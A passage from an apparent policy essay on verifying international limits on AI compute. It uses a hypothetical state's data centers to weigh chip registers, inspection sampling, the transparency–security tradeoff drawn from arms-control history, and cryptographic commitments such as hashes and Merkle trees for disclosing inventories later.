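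The sample has to be random across the whole register. About 68 of the 150 checks would then fall at A1 and 5 at A8, in proportion to the number of chips at each site. If inspectors weren't allowed into A1 and all the missing chips were registered there, every check at the other sites would pass. State A also shouldn't learn the selected serial numbers in advance, because it would then only need to make sure those 150 chips were present. The inspectors should arrive at all eight sites on the same day, have staff stop all movement of chips, and only then draw the numbers.

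Checking all eight chips in a server does not count as eight independent checks, because State A could remove whole servers. If it removed 320 complete servers, 2 percent of its 16,000 servers would be missing, and inspectors would have to visit about 150 servers. If it instead removed the same number of chips by taking one from each of 2,560 servers, 16 percent of the servers would have a gap, and checking all eight chips in 18 servers would be enough. State A would be wise to take whole servers, so inspectors should plan for that.

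A single missing chip doesn't prove cheating. If half a percent of the entries in an honest register had clerical errors, 150 checks would find at least one error more than half the time. A larger sample distinguishes clerical errors from cheating. In 1,000 checks, clerical errors alone would produce about 5 mismatches, while the same errors plus the chips missing in Case 2 would produce about 25.

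### From the register to the floor, and back

The checks so far start with the register. An inspector draws a serial number, goes to the declared rack and looks for the chip. This tests whether the chips State A listed are where it says they are.

Inspectors should also check from the floor to the register, by choosing a random rack position from the building plan, reading the serial number on whatever is there, and looking it up. Suppose State A had put 2,000 unlisted newer chips in spare racks at A3, next to the 12,000 it had declared. Checks that start with the register would never find them, because their numbers aren't on it. But one chip in seven on the floor would be unlisted, so 20 random checks starting from the floor would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Such checks can also reveal a copied serial number, if inspectors at another site find the same number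 on a different chip.

In Case 2, a register makes detection likely for a modest amount of work, but it doesn't measure the loss very well. If 3 of the 150 chips were missing, the total number missing could plausibly range from about 500 to 7,300, so the inspectors would have to follow up with a much larger count.

State A would then have to explain what happened to particular chips. If it had sold them, it could produce the contract, and the buyer could confirm the serial numbers. If it had scrapped them, it should have certificates. If it had moved them to a secret site, the register wouldn't show where. But if someone later found one of the chips and State A hadn't removed its identifier, the number would show that the chip came from A1, which a satellite photograph of a suspicious building couldn't show.

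### Why Case 1 needs production records

Neither kind of check can detect State A's ninth cluster, because its chips aren't on the register and inspectors don't know where it is. They could examine all 128,000 declared chips, find every one in order, and still miss the cluster.

Production records can show that something is missing. Suppose the cluster consists of 2,000 newer chips, and the makers' records cover everything they have delivered to State A's government and its contractors.

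| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Delivered, according to the makers | 134,000 |
| Destroyed, with certificates | −1,500 |
| Sent abroad and confirmed by the receiver | −2,500 |
| Should be on the register | 130,000 |
| On the register | 128,000 |
| Unexplained | 2,000 |

With serial numbers, the inspectors would know which 2,000 chips to ask about, when the chips left the factory and who signed for them. As with the gap at Megaspeed, they still wouldn't know where the chips were, but they would have grounds to demand an explanation without finding the building.

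State A can defeat this check by buying chips through a front company in another country. The makers' records would then show a delivery to that country, and State A's own figures would still balance. To catch this, verifiers have to reconcile worldwide production against all the registers, so that every chip appears in one of them. If a few large countries stayed outside the agreement, many chips could go untracked.

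A register could also miss chips held by small owners. The MIRI draft doesn't require registration below 16 H100-equivalents, and six of State A's newer chips count as only 15. State A could claim that it had sold the missing 2,000 chips to 334 small businesses, six or fewer to each. Under the draft, governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of loose chips. Scher and colleagues considered formal registration of these sales but left it out, partly because they expect few loose chips to remain unaccounted for. Recording at least the first buyer of every chip would be safer for tracking down state compute.

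Under Article VI of the draft, inspectors would track new chips from the making of memory and processors through testing, packaging and assembly to installation at a declared site. Factories that couldn't meet the tracking requirements would have to stop making AI chips. There is a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors watch the gates of former missile plants, weigh departing vehicles and x-ray some of them. Chips are harder to police at a gate because a few boxes of them fit in a car, while a missile needs a large truck, and because nobody can tell what a chip does from the outside. The draft suggests recognising AI chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, which an inspector can check against the design.

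Older chips are a weak point because nobody watched them leave the factory. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of the millions of AI chips that already existed in 2024. A manufacturer may still have the serial number and the name of the first customer, often a company that assembles servers, but the chip may since have passed through a cloud company, a bankruptcy sale and two dealers. If State A says it sold 2,000 old chips to a dealer that no longer exists, the claim may be true, but other states may have no way to check it.

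Chips that a country makes for itself are an even bigger problem. The records for imported chips come from a foreign company with no reason to help State A, but State A has power over the factory, serial numbers and records for chips made at home. It could leave some of those chips unnumbered and produce a register that matches the factory's records exactly.

### Chips or buildings?

Scher and Thiergart give three arguments for concentrating on chips rather than data centers. All three are persuasive for chips that leave a monitored factory, but weaker for chips made in China and for those already sold.

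They argue first that nobody can reliably detect the data centers that matter, because distributed training would let a state combine many clusters small enough to hide. The evidence on small sites supports them, but they add the condition that the state must first have the chips. Tracking is supposed to stop a state from acquiring them, which doesn't help with chips it already holds secretly. Scher and Thiergart themselves expect lost or stolen AI chips to be difficult to find, since they are hard to tell from other computers at a distance. Searching for buildings is therefore still necessary for the existing stock, even if it often fails.

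Their second argument is that AI chips are much closer than data centers to what an agreement regulates, since most data centers do no AI work. This is a good objection to listing all data centers but a weaker one to a site list like State A's, which includes only buildings with AI chips. A register doesn't keep inspectors out of sensitive buildings either, because somebody has to go in and read the serial numbers.

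The third argument, that the supply chain is narrow, is the strongest. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips. The MIRI draft adds that most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants support, and that two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Watching all of these places would take far fewer inspectors than searching a large country for hidden clusters.

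China's own industry is the main exception, and the MIRI draft mentions it only briefly. A cluster the size of the one in Case 1 would take about 6,250 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each with roughly 0.8 times the computing speed of an H100. That is 4 percent of the 150,000 that Epoch AI estimated for the third quarter of 2025. An outside estimate could not detect a gap that small. Even inspectors in the factory might miss it, because chip plants routinely reject a much larger share of their output as defective, and a dishonest plant could record good chips as rejects. Inspectors would need to count the rejects and watch them being destroyed. They could also compare the number of finished chips with the amount of memory delivered. This check is strong while the memory comes from abroad, but weaker once China makes its own.

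Chips sold before tracking began should make up a shrinking share of the total. If tracking began today and the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, today's chips would make up 38 percent of the total after one year, 15 percent after two and 6 percent after three. A treaty that limited production would slow this down. The number of hidden chips would also fall more slowly than their share. The million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expected to stay unaccounted for would be enough for 200 clusters of 5,000. AI chips typically last only a few years, so many of those a state hid in 2026 would probably be broken or badly outdated by the early 2030s. Until then, better algorithms could make the surviving chips more dangerous each year.

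## The intrusion and secrecy costs of each level

Almost every check described so far requires State A to show a rival something that would also help the rival in a war. A plan of A3 lets an inspector look for hidden rooms, but it also shows where the gas turbines are. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security tradeoff and argue that it is the main reason governments so seldom agree to limit weapons.

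### When monitoring makes a deal impossible

Coe and Vaynman argue that because arming is expensive ($2.7 trillion worldwide in 2016), two rivals should both prefer to agree on the likely outcome of an arms race and save the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of cheating. A country could dispel that fear by letting the other side inspect its arms, so Coe and Vaynman ask why it refuses.

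In their model, one country might arm, and the other monitors it and can respond with war or by arming too. Let τ be the probability that monitoring exposes a secret attempt to arm in a given period, and λ the probability that the attempt succeeds in that period. Let S be the benefit that both sides together get from a deal, and G what a cheat gains by arming successfully instead of being caught. If the cost of arming is negligible, cheating doesn't pay as long as

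> λ + τ(1 − λ) ≥ λ × G ÷ S

The left side is the probability that the cheating comes to light, either because the new arms appear or because monitors catch the attempt first. If G is five times S and an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, monitors have to catch at least 44 percent of attempts. If the chance of success is 15 percent, they have to catch at least 71 percent.

That is the minimum amount of monitoring, but there is also a maximum, because monitors see more than cheating. Beyond some point they would learn so much that their government would rather attack than keep the deal. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If monitoring exposed nothing except cheating, the two countries in the model could always reach a deal.

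The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspections because battleships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies could count them. The same powers never agreed to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers and inspections would have exposed too much else. A data center the size of A1 resembles a battleship in that spies can count it without inspections. Its chips are more like the aircraft, since they are small and the military ones are identical to the civilian ones.

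Iraq is a harder case to judge. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections in the 1990s and early 2000s even though he had given up his banned weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman argue that he did so because inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and the security office that protected him, and because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his domestic opponents. They conclude that there would have been no war without the tradeoff. That goes further than the evidence, since a US government that wanted him gone might not have accepted a clean result. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* similarly argues that monitoring matters only once both sides are open to a deal.

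Harack and colleagues apply the argument to AI. A military that regards its chips as crucial to its power won't want a rival to know where they all are. The tradeoff is milder when a check reveals little beyond compliance, and it disappears if the rival's spies already know everything the check would show. Harack and colleagues expect workable compromises for most of the agreements they examine.

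### What a rival learns

A national total reveals weakness as well as strength. State A's stock grew by 41 percent in 2026, while the world's grew roughly 2.6-fold, so State A's share of the world's AI compute fell from about 0.7 percent to 0.4 percent. A government that relied on its rivals overestimating its strength would not want to publish its total.

Britain was in this position in 1932. The Admiralty warned that inspections might reveal dangerously low stocks of war material, a shortage that was tolerable only while other countries didn't know about it. Ministers also feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The First Lord of the Admiralty called the problem the "bareness of the cupboard". For a country in that position, declaring even a national total may reveal too much.

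A site list reveals targets that a national total does not. Half of State A's compute is at A1, and 80 percent is at three sites. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon said in a statement in Fortune (2026) that the attacks damaged buildings and disrupted their power supply. US or Israeli forces reportedly hit a data center in Tehran the same month, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*.

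Iran had no trouble finding the data centers it struck, but in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, the British defence institute RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether US or Israeli forces used them. Cloud companies don't publish who their clients are or where they run each client's work. State A's list would supply that information for A2 and A3, because it names the defence ministry and the intelligence service as operators. It would also show an attacker which sites are lawful targets, since a data center that a military runs is one and a data center that does only civilian work is not. The health ministry's site might be safer, but only if the attacker cared about the law. RUSI thinks Iran may also have wanted to impose economic costs and disrupt daily life, and striking civilian sites serves those purposes well.

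The other columns hint at what each site is for. A3 plans to add 20,000 H100-equivalents to its 30,000 in 2027, so the intelligence service is preparing for much more work. It also generates its own power from gas, so a saboteur might attack the pipeline instead of the building. Coe and Vaynman warn that voluntary reports can allow inferences nobody intended, and the power column is a good example. With the published power needs of the two chip types, 1.4 and 2.4 kilowatts including cooling, a rival can work out what A2 contains:

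> 1.4 × older chips + 2.4 × newer chips = 38,000 kilowatts
>
> Older chips + 2.5 × newer chips = 30,000 H100-equivalents

The solution is about 3,600 newer chips. The true number is 4,000, and the error comes from rounding the megawatts. State A would have revealed the hardware mix at a military site without declaring it.

A serial register would show the exact mix of chips. If researchers found a security flaw in one production batch, a rival could also use the register to look up which of the intelligence service's racks contained those chips. The network links column would show how many chips can work together, and therefore the largest job each site can run on its own. The status column would show how quickly the hardware fails.

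Transfers between agencies would also be visible. Suppose State A moved 1,000 newer chips from its energy laboratory to its intelligence service. An updated site list would show one site losing 2,500 H100-equivalents and another gaining the same amount. A register would show that the same chips had moved. Under the MIRI draft's notice rule, the treaty's technical body would know about the move two weeks in advance.

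Information about suppliers may be the most sensitive part of a register. A chip's serial number can lead investigators to its first buyer, which is often enough to start tracing a smuggling route. If Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in China is roughly right, a full Chinese register would help the United States shut down the dealers who supplied those chips. Beijing would probably want a promise that nobody would use the register to enforce export controls. Such a promise would be hard to check, because American officials would still know what the register contained.

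### How far inspectors have to go

Checking a national total requires no visits at all, though the result is correspondingly weak. For a site list, inspectors need to enter the buildings. For a register, they also have to open servers. A rough estimate for State A depends on these assumptions:

- Inspectors work in pairs for eight hours a day, and each pair needs two days for travel, briefings and reports.
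- A pair can walk past 1,000 servers a day while comparing the rooms with the building plans.
- Opening a server, reading its eight chips and running a test takes a pair one hour.
- For the register, inspectors sample 150 servers from the list and another 20 from the floor at each site.

| Declaration | Where inspectors go | Inspector-days per round |
|---|---|---|
| National total | Nowhere | 0 |
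| Site list | All halls at eight sites | 64 |
| Serial register, by sample | All halls, and inside 310 servers | 154 |
| Serial register, every chip | Inside all 16,000 servers | About 4,000 |

The site list takes 32 inspector-days for travel and paperwork and another 32 for walking the halls. The sampled register needs more people because inspectors have to arrive at all eight sites on the same day. With three pairs of inspectors at A1, two at A2 and one at each of the other six sites, 22 inspectors could finish in about eight working days. Four rounds a year would add up to less than three full-time jobs.

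Labour is therefore not the main obstacle for a country of this size. A country with 5 million chips would need nearly 1,500 inspector-days just to open enough servers to catch the same 2,560 missing chips, which is still manageable for a large power. State A would worry more that the inspectors might copy data or plant a device. At A3 alone, foreign inspectors would spend 34 hours working inside the intelligence service's servers, and State A would have to watch them constantly or replace every server they had touched.

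### Protecting secrets, and what it costs in proof

State A could declare ranges instead of figures. For example, its list could put A8 between 1,000 and 5,000 H100-equivalents, A4 to A7 between 5,000 and 20,000 each, A2 and A3 between 20,000 and 50,000 each, and A1 between 50,000 and 150,000. A rival would know where the sites were but only roughly how much compute each had. The list would fit any total from 111,000 to 335,000, so nobody could use it to check the declared 200,000. A1's range would hide the chips missing in Case 2. The cluster in Case 1 would still be a violation because it isn't on the list. Ranges mostly give up correctness, which is a reasonable trade-off if hidden sites are the main worry.

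Delay protects movements and future plans but does not hide buildings, which stay where they are. Delay is risky if the agreement bans large training runs. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, the 2,560 chips missing in Case 2 could reach the prohibited level of 10^24 operations in four and a half days if they were H100s. A register 90 days out of date would leave time for twenty such runs. If two countries only want to avoid an arms race, a delay of a few months matters much less.

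Another option is to restrict who receives the declaration. Giving the site list only to the rival keeps it from terrorists and third countries, but the rival is the most dangerous reader. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that sees everything and reports only whether the country complied. Both sides would then have to trust it to report what it found and to keep out spies, and the record of the inspection teams in Iraq gives little reason for that trust. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from helping, because a journalist or technician who comes across a military data center can't tell that it is missing from a list they have never seen.

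Managed access lets inspectors in under agreed limits. During the first negotiations over intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections anywhere at any time. American officials later realised that they couldn't accept this, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right to enter US weapons plants. The 1987 treaty allowed intrusive monitoring but with narrower access. At one production plant, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Both governments knew that some violations might go undetected and considered the checks good enough.

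At A3, managed access could mean escorted routes, covers over unrelated equipment and a ban on inspectors' own electronics. The more space stays covered, the more State A could hide. If it closed off enough space for 150 servers, a tenth of the number declared at A3, it could hide 3,000 H100-equivalents there. Those servers would draw about 2.9 megawatts with cooling, so inspectors could ask to meter the closed area's electricity instead of entering it. They could not read serial numbers there, but metering would make a cluster of that size hard to conceal.

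State A could also keep its AI chips away from other secrets. Harack and colleagues list this among their best practices, and it follows from Coe and Vaynman's argument that the tradeoff is worst where a monitored object shares a building with something sensitive. If the defence ministry's chips were in a plain building outside the base, inspectors could visit without seeing aircraft or codebooks. Moving them would cost money and might slow urgent military work. More seriously, an agreement that declared bases free of AI chips and kept inspectors out would make the bases ideal places to hide chips. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar gap. According to Coe and Vaynman, it provided for extensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They defend this gap as necessary to get any deal. For compute, a limited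 right to conduct challenge inspections at bases would be a better compromise, since a base without AI chips should have few large server halls to show inspectors.

Limiting the scope of a declaration is simpler. Baker and colleagues warn that unrestrained verification could compromise sensitive information, and one of their safeguards is to cover only large-scale compute. But as the counting rules showed, a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents would leave a fifth of State A's stock undeclared. A state can also be vague about where a chip is. Scher and Thiergart note that remote location checks might reveal only a general location, which would be easier for a military to accept. But an inspector who can't go to the rack has to rely entirely on the chip's key.

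### The lists that India and Pakistan exchange

India and Pakistan, two hostile nuclear powers, already exchange a site list every year. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Pakistan feared a similar attack on its own nuclear sites (Akhtar and Neog, *Through the Sands of Time*, 2024). In 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations and to report the latitude and longitude of their own every 1 January. Officials in both capitals hand over the lists simultaneously. The latest exchange was the 35th in a row (News On AIR, *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement*, 2026), and it came only months after India's Operation Sindoor against Pakistan.

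Nobody verifies the lists that India and Pakistan exchange. Pakistan originally wanted a clause on regular contacts about implementation, but India suspected that Pakistan would use it to introduce inspections, and Pakistan gave way (Mehmood 2024, *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*). Each side has questioned whether the other's list is complete. In January 1992, days after the first exchange, anonymous Pakistani officials told a journalist that India had left out important sites, but neither government confirmed this. Akhtar and Neog conclude that outsiders can't know whether the lists are complete.

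Mehmood argues that leaving out a site wouldn't break the agreement, because each country may choose what to list. The wording doesn't clearly support him, since the text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988) requires each country to report "its nuclear installations and facilities", defines them broadly and includes no explicit right to omit any. Still, he is probably right that both governments find the vagueness convenient.

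One critic told Mehmood that the lists could help an aggressor plan a surprise attack. Mehmood answers that the coordinates are too vague. The 1999 lists, the only ones available to the public, give degrees and minutes but no seconds. He calculates that, with other sources of imprecision, each site could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 3 to 6 kilometres. The larger circle covers 113 square kilometres. For some sensitive sites, the two countries give the coordinates of a nearby town.

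The same trick would do little to hide State A's big sites, because anyone with satellite images could find a 109-megawatt data center in an area that size. It might hide A8, which draws 6 megawatts and looks like an ordinary building. But it would also weaken the list as evidence, because State A could pass off an undeclared hall nearby as A8.

The pledge not to attack is the more interesting part to copy because it gives a country something in return for revealing its sites. Mehmood believes it also let both militaries spend less on air defences around their nuclear sites. But fear of radioactive fallout gives India and Pakistan an extra reason to spare those sites, and bombing a data center releases no radiation. In 1994 and 1998, India proposed extending the pledge to cities and economic targets, but Pakistan refused, partly because threatening such targets helps it deter a stronger neighbour.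 A rival that expected A2 to direct strikes against its own forces would have similar reasons to refuse. A pledge only against peacetime sabotage and cyberattacks seems more realistic.

Drafters could also strengthen the incentive to list every site. The 1988 promise covers any nuclear installation, listed or not, so neither country loses protection by leaving one out. A compute agreement could instead protect only listed sites. That would give State A some reason to declare the ninth cluster in Case 1, although a government confident that nobody would find the cluster might not care.

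### Does more detail always cost more secrecy?

If the same reader receives all three declarations in full, a register reveals more than a site list, and a site list reveals more than a total. But states can choose who sees each declaration and which columns it includes, which can change this order.

| Arrangement | What the public learns | What the rival learns | Case 1 (unlisted cluster) | Case 2 (missing chips) |
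|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public site list | All sites and their capacities | The same | Exposed if someone finds the cluster | Exposed only by a full count |
| Full register, seen only by an inspectorate | Nothing | Whether State A passed | Exposed if production records are complete | Exposed by sampling |
| Serial numbers without locations, given to the rival | Nothing | Chip models and suppliers | Exposed if production records are complete | Not exposed |

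A confidential register can reveal less to the world than a public site list while letting inspectors verify more. However, a leak would expose every entry at once. State A could reduce that risk by keeping the register itself and committing to its contents cryptographically, so that inspectors would see only the entries they checked.

Serial numbers without locations are more detailed than a site list but reveal no targets. A rival could still check them against chipmakers' records, but it could not confirm where State A kept the chips or whether they still existed.

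Declaring some details would reveal almost nothing because they are already public. Epoch AI, for example, publishes the locations and estimated capacities of 99 large data centers. Satellites are much more useful for locating a large site than for identifying its user, so the operator's name may be more sensitive than the address. Listing a small military site could reveal more, since a rival may not know that it exists.

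This means that some countries would give up more secrecy than others by publishing the same list. American data centers show up in permits and company announcements, while Chinese ones are harder to study from outside. During the Cold War, the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage and pressed for inspections, which the more closed Soviet Union resisted. China would likewise give up more secrecy than the United States by publishing a list of commercial sites. Both would give up a good deal by listing their classified clusters.

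## Committing to a full inventory before disclosing it

State A may refuse to show a rival its register today but still want the rival to believe the register when State A discloses it in five years. By then, the rival would suspect that officials had rewritten the awkward lines. To prevent this, State A can complete the register now, publish a 64-character code calculated from the whole register, and reveal the lines later, when anyone can check them against the code. Cryptographers call this a commitment. It must be hiding, meaning that the code reveals nothing about the register, and binding, meaning that State A can't later produce a different register that matches the code.

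The U.S. National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) suggested commitments as a way out of a chicken-and-egg problem. The United States and Russia would exchange detailed warhead inventories only once they trusted each other, but exchanging inventories was one of the ways to build trust. While they waited, they would lose the chance to confirm what each was building and dismantling. In June 1995, according to the report's chapter on nuclear weapons, the United States proposed a confidential exchange of only totals, but Russia declined to discuss the draft.

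Glaser and Philippe explored such a scheme for limits on warheads in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017). Philippe, Glaser and Felten adapted it to North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). Under American plans, North Korea would have declared the location, type and status of every nuclear weapon. If talks then collapsed, the United States would have had a target list. Under the scheme, North Korean diplomats would bring a short code on a piece of paper, committing them to a full list of sites, and reveal the sites one by one as the talks progressed.

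Philippe and colleagues suggest other uses for their scheme, such as US–Russian arms reductions and lists of polluters, but not AI chips, so applying it to State A is an analogy. The closest work on AI involves commitments to a data center's activity, not its hardware. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping every data cable between a cluster and the outside world and publishing codes for the traffic, so that an auditor could later demand the original of any part. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a wider system based on the same kind of evidence.

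### Turning a register into 64 characters

A hash function is a calculation that turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and the slightest change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a widely used standard function, the hashes of two nearly identical words begin like this:

> hello: 2cf24dba…
>
> Hello: 185f8db3…

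Each full hash has 64 characters, or 256 bits. A computer can calculate it almost instantly, but nobody knows how to recover the text from the hash except by guessing.

Finding two texts with the same hash is also infeasible. If State A could do that, it could write an honest register and a false one with the same hash, and later reveal whichever suited it. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts. A machine making a billion billion attempts per second would need around 11 trillion years.

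Mathematicians sometimes find shortcuts for breaking hash functions. In 2005 the National Research Council knew of no flaw in SHA-1, an older hash function, but in 2017 researchers produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Cryptographers had expected this for years, so a government would probably have had time to renew its commitments with a better function.

Rivals may also suspect each other's hash functions of containing secret weaknesses. State A can address this by publishing two hashes of its register, using one function chosen by each side. It would then have to break both functions to pass off a false register. This protects secrecy less well, because a rival would need to recover the text from only one of the hashes. Philippe and colleagues therefore point to more complex ways of combining the functions that also protect secrecy, as long as one of them is sound.

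### Revealing one entry at a time

If State A published a single hash of the whole register, it would have to reveal all 128,000 lines to prove what it had written about one chip, because the rival needs the full text to recalculate the hash. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing in stages. For the site list, State A hashes each of the eight entries. It then joins the hashes in pairs (A1 with A2, A3 with A4 and so on) and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. It repeats this to get two hashes, and again to get one, called the root. It publishes only the root.

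Suppose State A wants to reveal A3. It sends the rival A3's entry and three companion hashes: A4's, the joint hash of A1 and A2, and the joint hash of A5 to A8. The rival then works up the tree:

1. Hash the entry for A3.
2. Join the result to A4's hash, and hash the pair.
3. Join the result to the hash of A1 and A2, and hash again.
4. Join the result to the hash of A5 to A8, and hash again.

If the final result matches the published root, A3's entry appeared word for word in the original list. The rival still can't read the entries for the other seven sites.

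Doubling the number of entries adds only one companion hash, so the method works easily for a register too.

| Declaration | Entries | Companion hashes for one proof | Size of those hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A's site list | 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| State A's register | 128,000 | 17 | 544 bytes |
| Register of a country with 5 million chips | 5,000,000 | 23 | 736 bytes |

State A's register needs 17 because 2^16 is only 65,536, while 2^17 is 131,072.

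### Random numbers against guessing

Although a hash can't be reversed, anyone can guess a short, predictable text and check whether its hash matches. Felten, one of the designers of the North Korean scheme, explained this in *Does Hashing Make Data "Anonymous"?* (2012), a post for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). There are only a billion possible Social Security numbers, he wrote, so a laptop could hash them all in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee. In 2024 FTC staff wrote that this now takes seconds.

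State A's register would be even easier to guess. Suppose State A reveals the line for chip HC-0481723, which is in server 3 of rack 14 at A1. One of the companion hashes is the hash of the next line. The rival would guess that the next line is for HC-0481724, in the same server and with the same arrival date, try the few possible statuses, and find that "broken" matches. The next two companion hashes cover the two lines after that and the four after those. The rival could guess these lines the same way, so by revealing one chip, State A would have revealed all eight in the server.

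Real identifiers can be predictable too. According to Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, many chips carry a number that typically encodes the production lot, the silicon wafer and the chip's position on that wafer.

State A can prevent guessing by adding a different long random number to each line before hashing it, and keeping that number secret until it reveals the line. The National Research Council calculated that with a 1,024-bit random number, any possible entry would fit the published hash in an enormous number of ways, so even unlimited computing power couldn't identify the true one. A 256-bit number is plenty against real computers, and adds only about 4 megabytes for 128,000 lines. State A has to guard the random numbers as carefully as the register itself.

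The length of a proof can also reveal roughly how many sites or chips State A has. If State A builds the smallest tree that fits, a rival that sees three companion hashes in a proof can infer that State A has between five and eight sites, and a rival that sees 17 can infer that State A has between 65,537 and 131,072 chips. The National Research Council suggested hiding the total with dummy records. If State A added dummy records until the tree had 1,048,576 entries, each proof would have 20 companion hashes, and the rival would learn only that State A had at most about a million chips.

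### An entry for every place on the map

For sites, Philippe and colleagues hide the number by giving every place in the country its own entry. Their grid for North Korea runs from 37.5 to 43.5 degrees north and from 124 to 131 degrees east, with a point for every minute of latitude and longitude (a sixtieth of a degree):

> 7 × 60 × 6 × 60 = 151,200 points

The entry for each point on the grid either describes a site or states that there is none. North Korea was expected to have about 100 to 200 sites to declare, so almost every entry would be empty, but outsiders could not tell which. The size of the tree depends only on the size of the country and the fineness of the grid.

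A point's coordinates also fix its position in the tree. In binary, North Korea's two grid coordinates together make a string of 18 ones and zeros, and each digit stands for a left or right turn on the way down from the root. For State A, suppose that a grid from 42.5 to 46 degrees south and from 126 to 129.5 degrees west covers the whole country. It has 210 × 210 = 44,100 points and needs 16 digits. Counting from the north-west corner, A3 is in row 202 and column 183:

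> 202 = 11001010 and 183 = 10110111, so the path to A3 is 1100101010110111

The grid's main advantage is that State A can prove that it declared nothing at a given place. With an ordinary list, it could do that only by revealing every entry. A rival that suspects a building sends its coordinates, and State A reveals the entry for that point. If the entry describes a site, the two sides plan an inspection to check the description. If the entry is empty, Philippe and colleagues would require a special inspection, similar to the challenge inspections already described, to show that nothing forbidden is happening there.

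If the site list were just a secret document in a ministry, officials could add the ninth cluster from Case 1 on the day the rival asked about it. Once they have published the root, they can't add it. They would have to reveal an empty entry, and an inspection would then prove that the declaration was false when it was made.

State A might therefore prefer to include the cluster from the start, especially as the entry would initially stay secret. Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of exposure would give North Korea the same incentive to declare everything. Their argument is reasonable for a site that the other side is likely to find, but less convincing for a 5-megawatt cluster that satellites would probably miss.

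Drafters would have to limit the number of questions, because a rival could otherwise ask about all 44,100 points and get the complete site list. They would also need a rule for buildings near a boundary, because neighbouring points on State A's grid are only about 1.9 kilometres apart north to south and 1.3 kilometres apart east to west.

The same layout could work for chips, with one place in the tree for every possible serial number. State A's serial numbers have one of two prefixes followed by seven digits, so there are 20 million possible numbers, and a proof would take 25 companion hashes. An inspector who found a chip in a warehouse could then ask State A to reveal the entry for its number. The layout would also stop State A from listing a missing chip twice, once at A1 and once at A2, and revealing whichever line suited the inspection. Real identifiers may have too many possible values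 for such a tree, but Philippe and colleagues mention other cryptographic structures that don't need to store an entry for every empty place.

### Layers within an entry

State A doesn't have to reveal a whole entry at once. In the 2019 scheme, the outer message for a weapons storage site contains two random numbers, the type of facility, its coordinates, its status and the hash of an inner message. The inner message gives the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. The state can reveal it later, for example just before an inspection. For A3, three layers would make sense:

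| Layer | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Outer | Data center, in use, at 45.87 S, 126.44 W; hash of the middle layer |
| Middle | Intelligence service; 30,000 H100-equivalents; 29 megawatts; root of the inner layer |
| Inner | A separate Merkle tree with the serial numbers of A3's 12,000 chips |

The root would then fix the site list and the register at the same time, although State A might reveal the register years after the site list. Each layer needs its own random number. Otherwise, a rival that had seen the outer layer could try likely capacities until it found the one in the middle layer.

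One of the two random numbers in the outer message comes from the other side, which proves that State A wrote the message after receiving that number. The root's publication date proves that State A wrote the message before then. State A could sign a new commitment every 90 days and include the hash of the previous one, which would bind it to its entire history of declarations. If someone found the cluster in Case 1 and State A claimed that the chips had arrived after 1 January, it would have to include them in the next commitment.

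A history like this could be useful even if State A revealed nothing for years. Once it opened the old registers, a rival could compare them with satellite images and chipmakers' records from the same period. If State A started keeping a register only when it was ready to disclose one, it would have to reconstruct those years from whatever paperwork had survived.

### Chips that move

The North Korean scheme assumes a freeze, in which the country agrees not to move weapons between sites. Chips are harder to freeze because they keep failing. At the failure rate assumed for the register, about 18 of State A's chips break every day, so a register completed on 1 January would be slightly wrong by 2 January.

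*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a protocol for warheads that move. Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of records that grows with every event, such as a transfer, repair or dismantling. Each record gives the time, place, operation, staff involved and warhead's status, along with the hash of the previous record. The owner sends the other country the root of a small Merkle tree made from these fields and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim about secret data is true without revealing the data.

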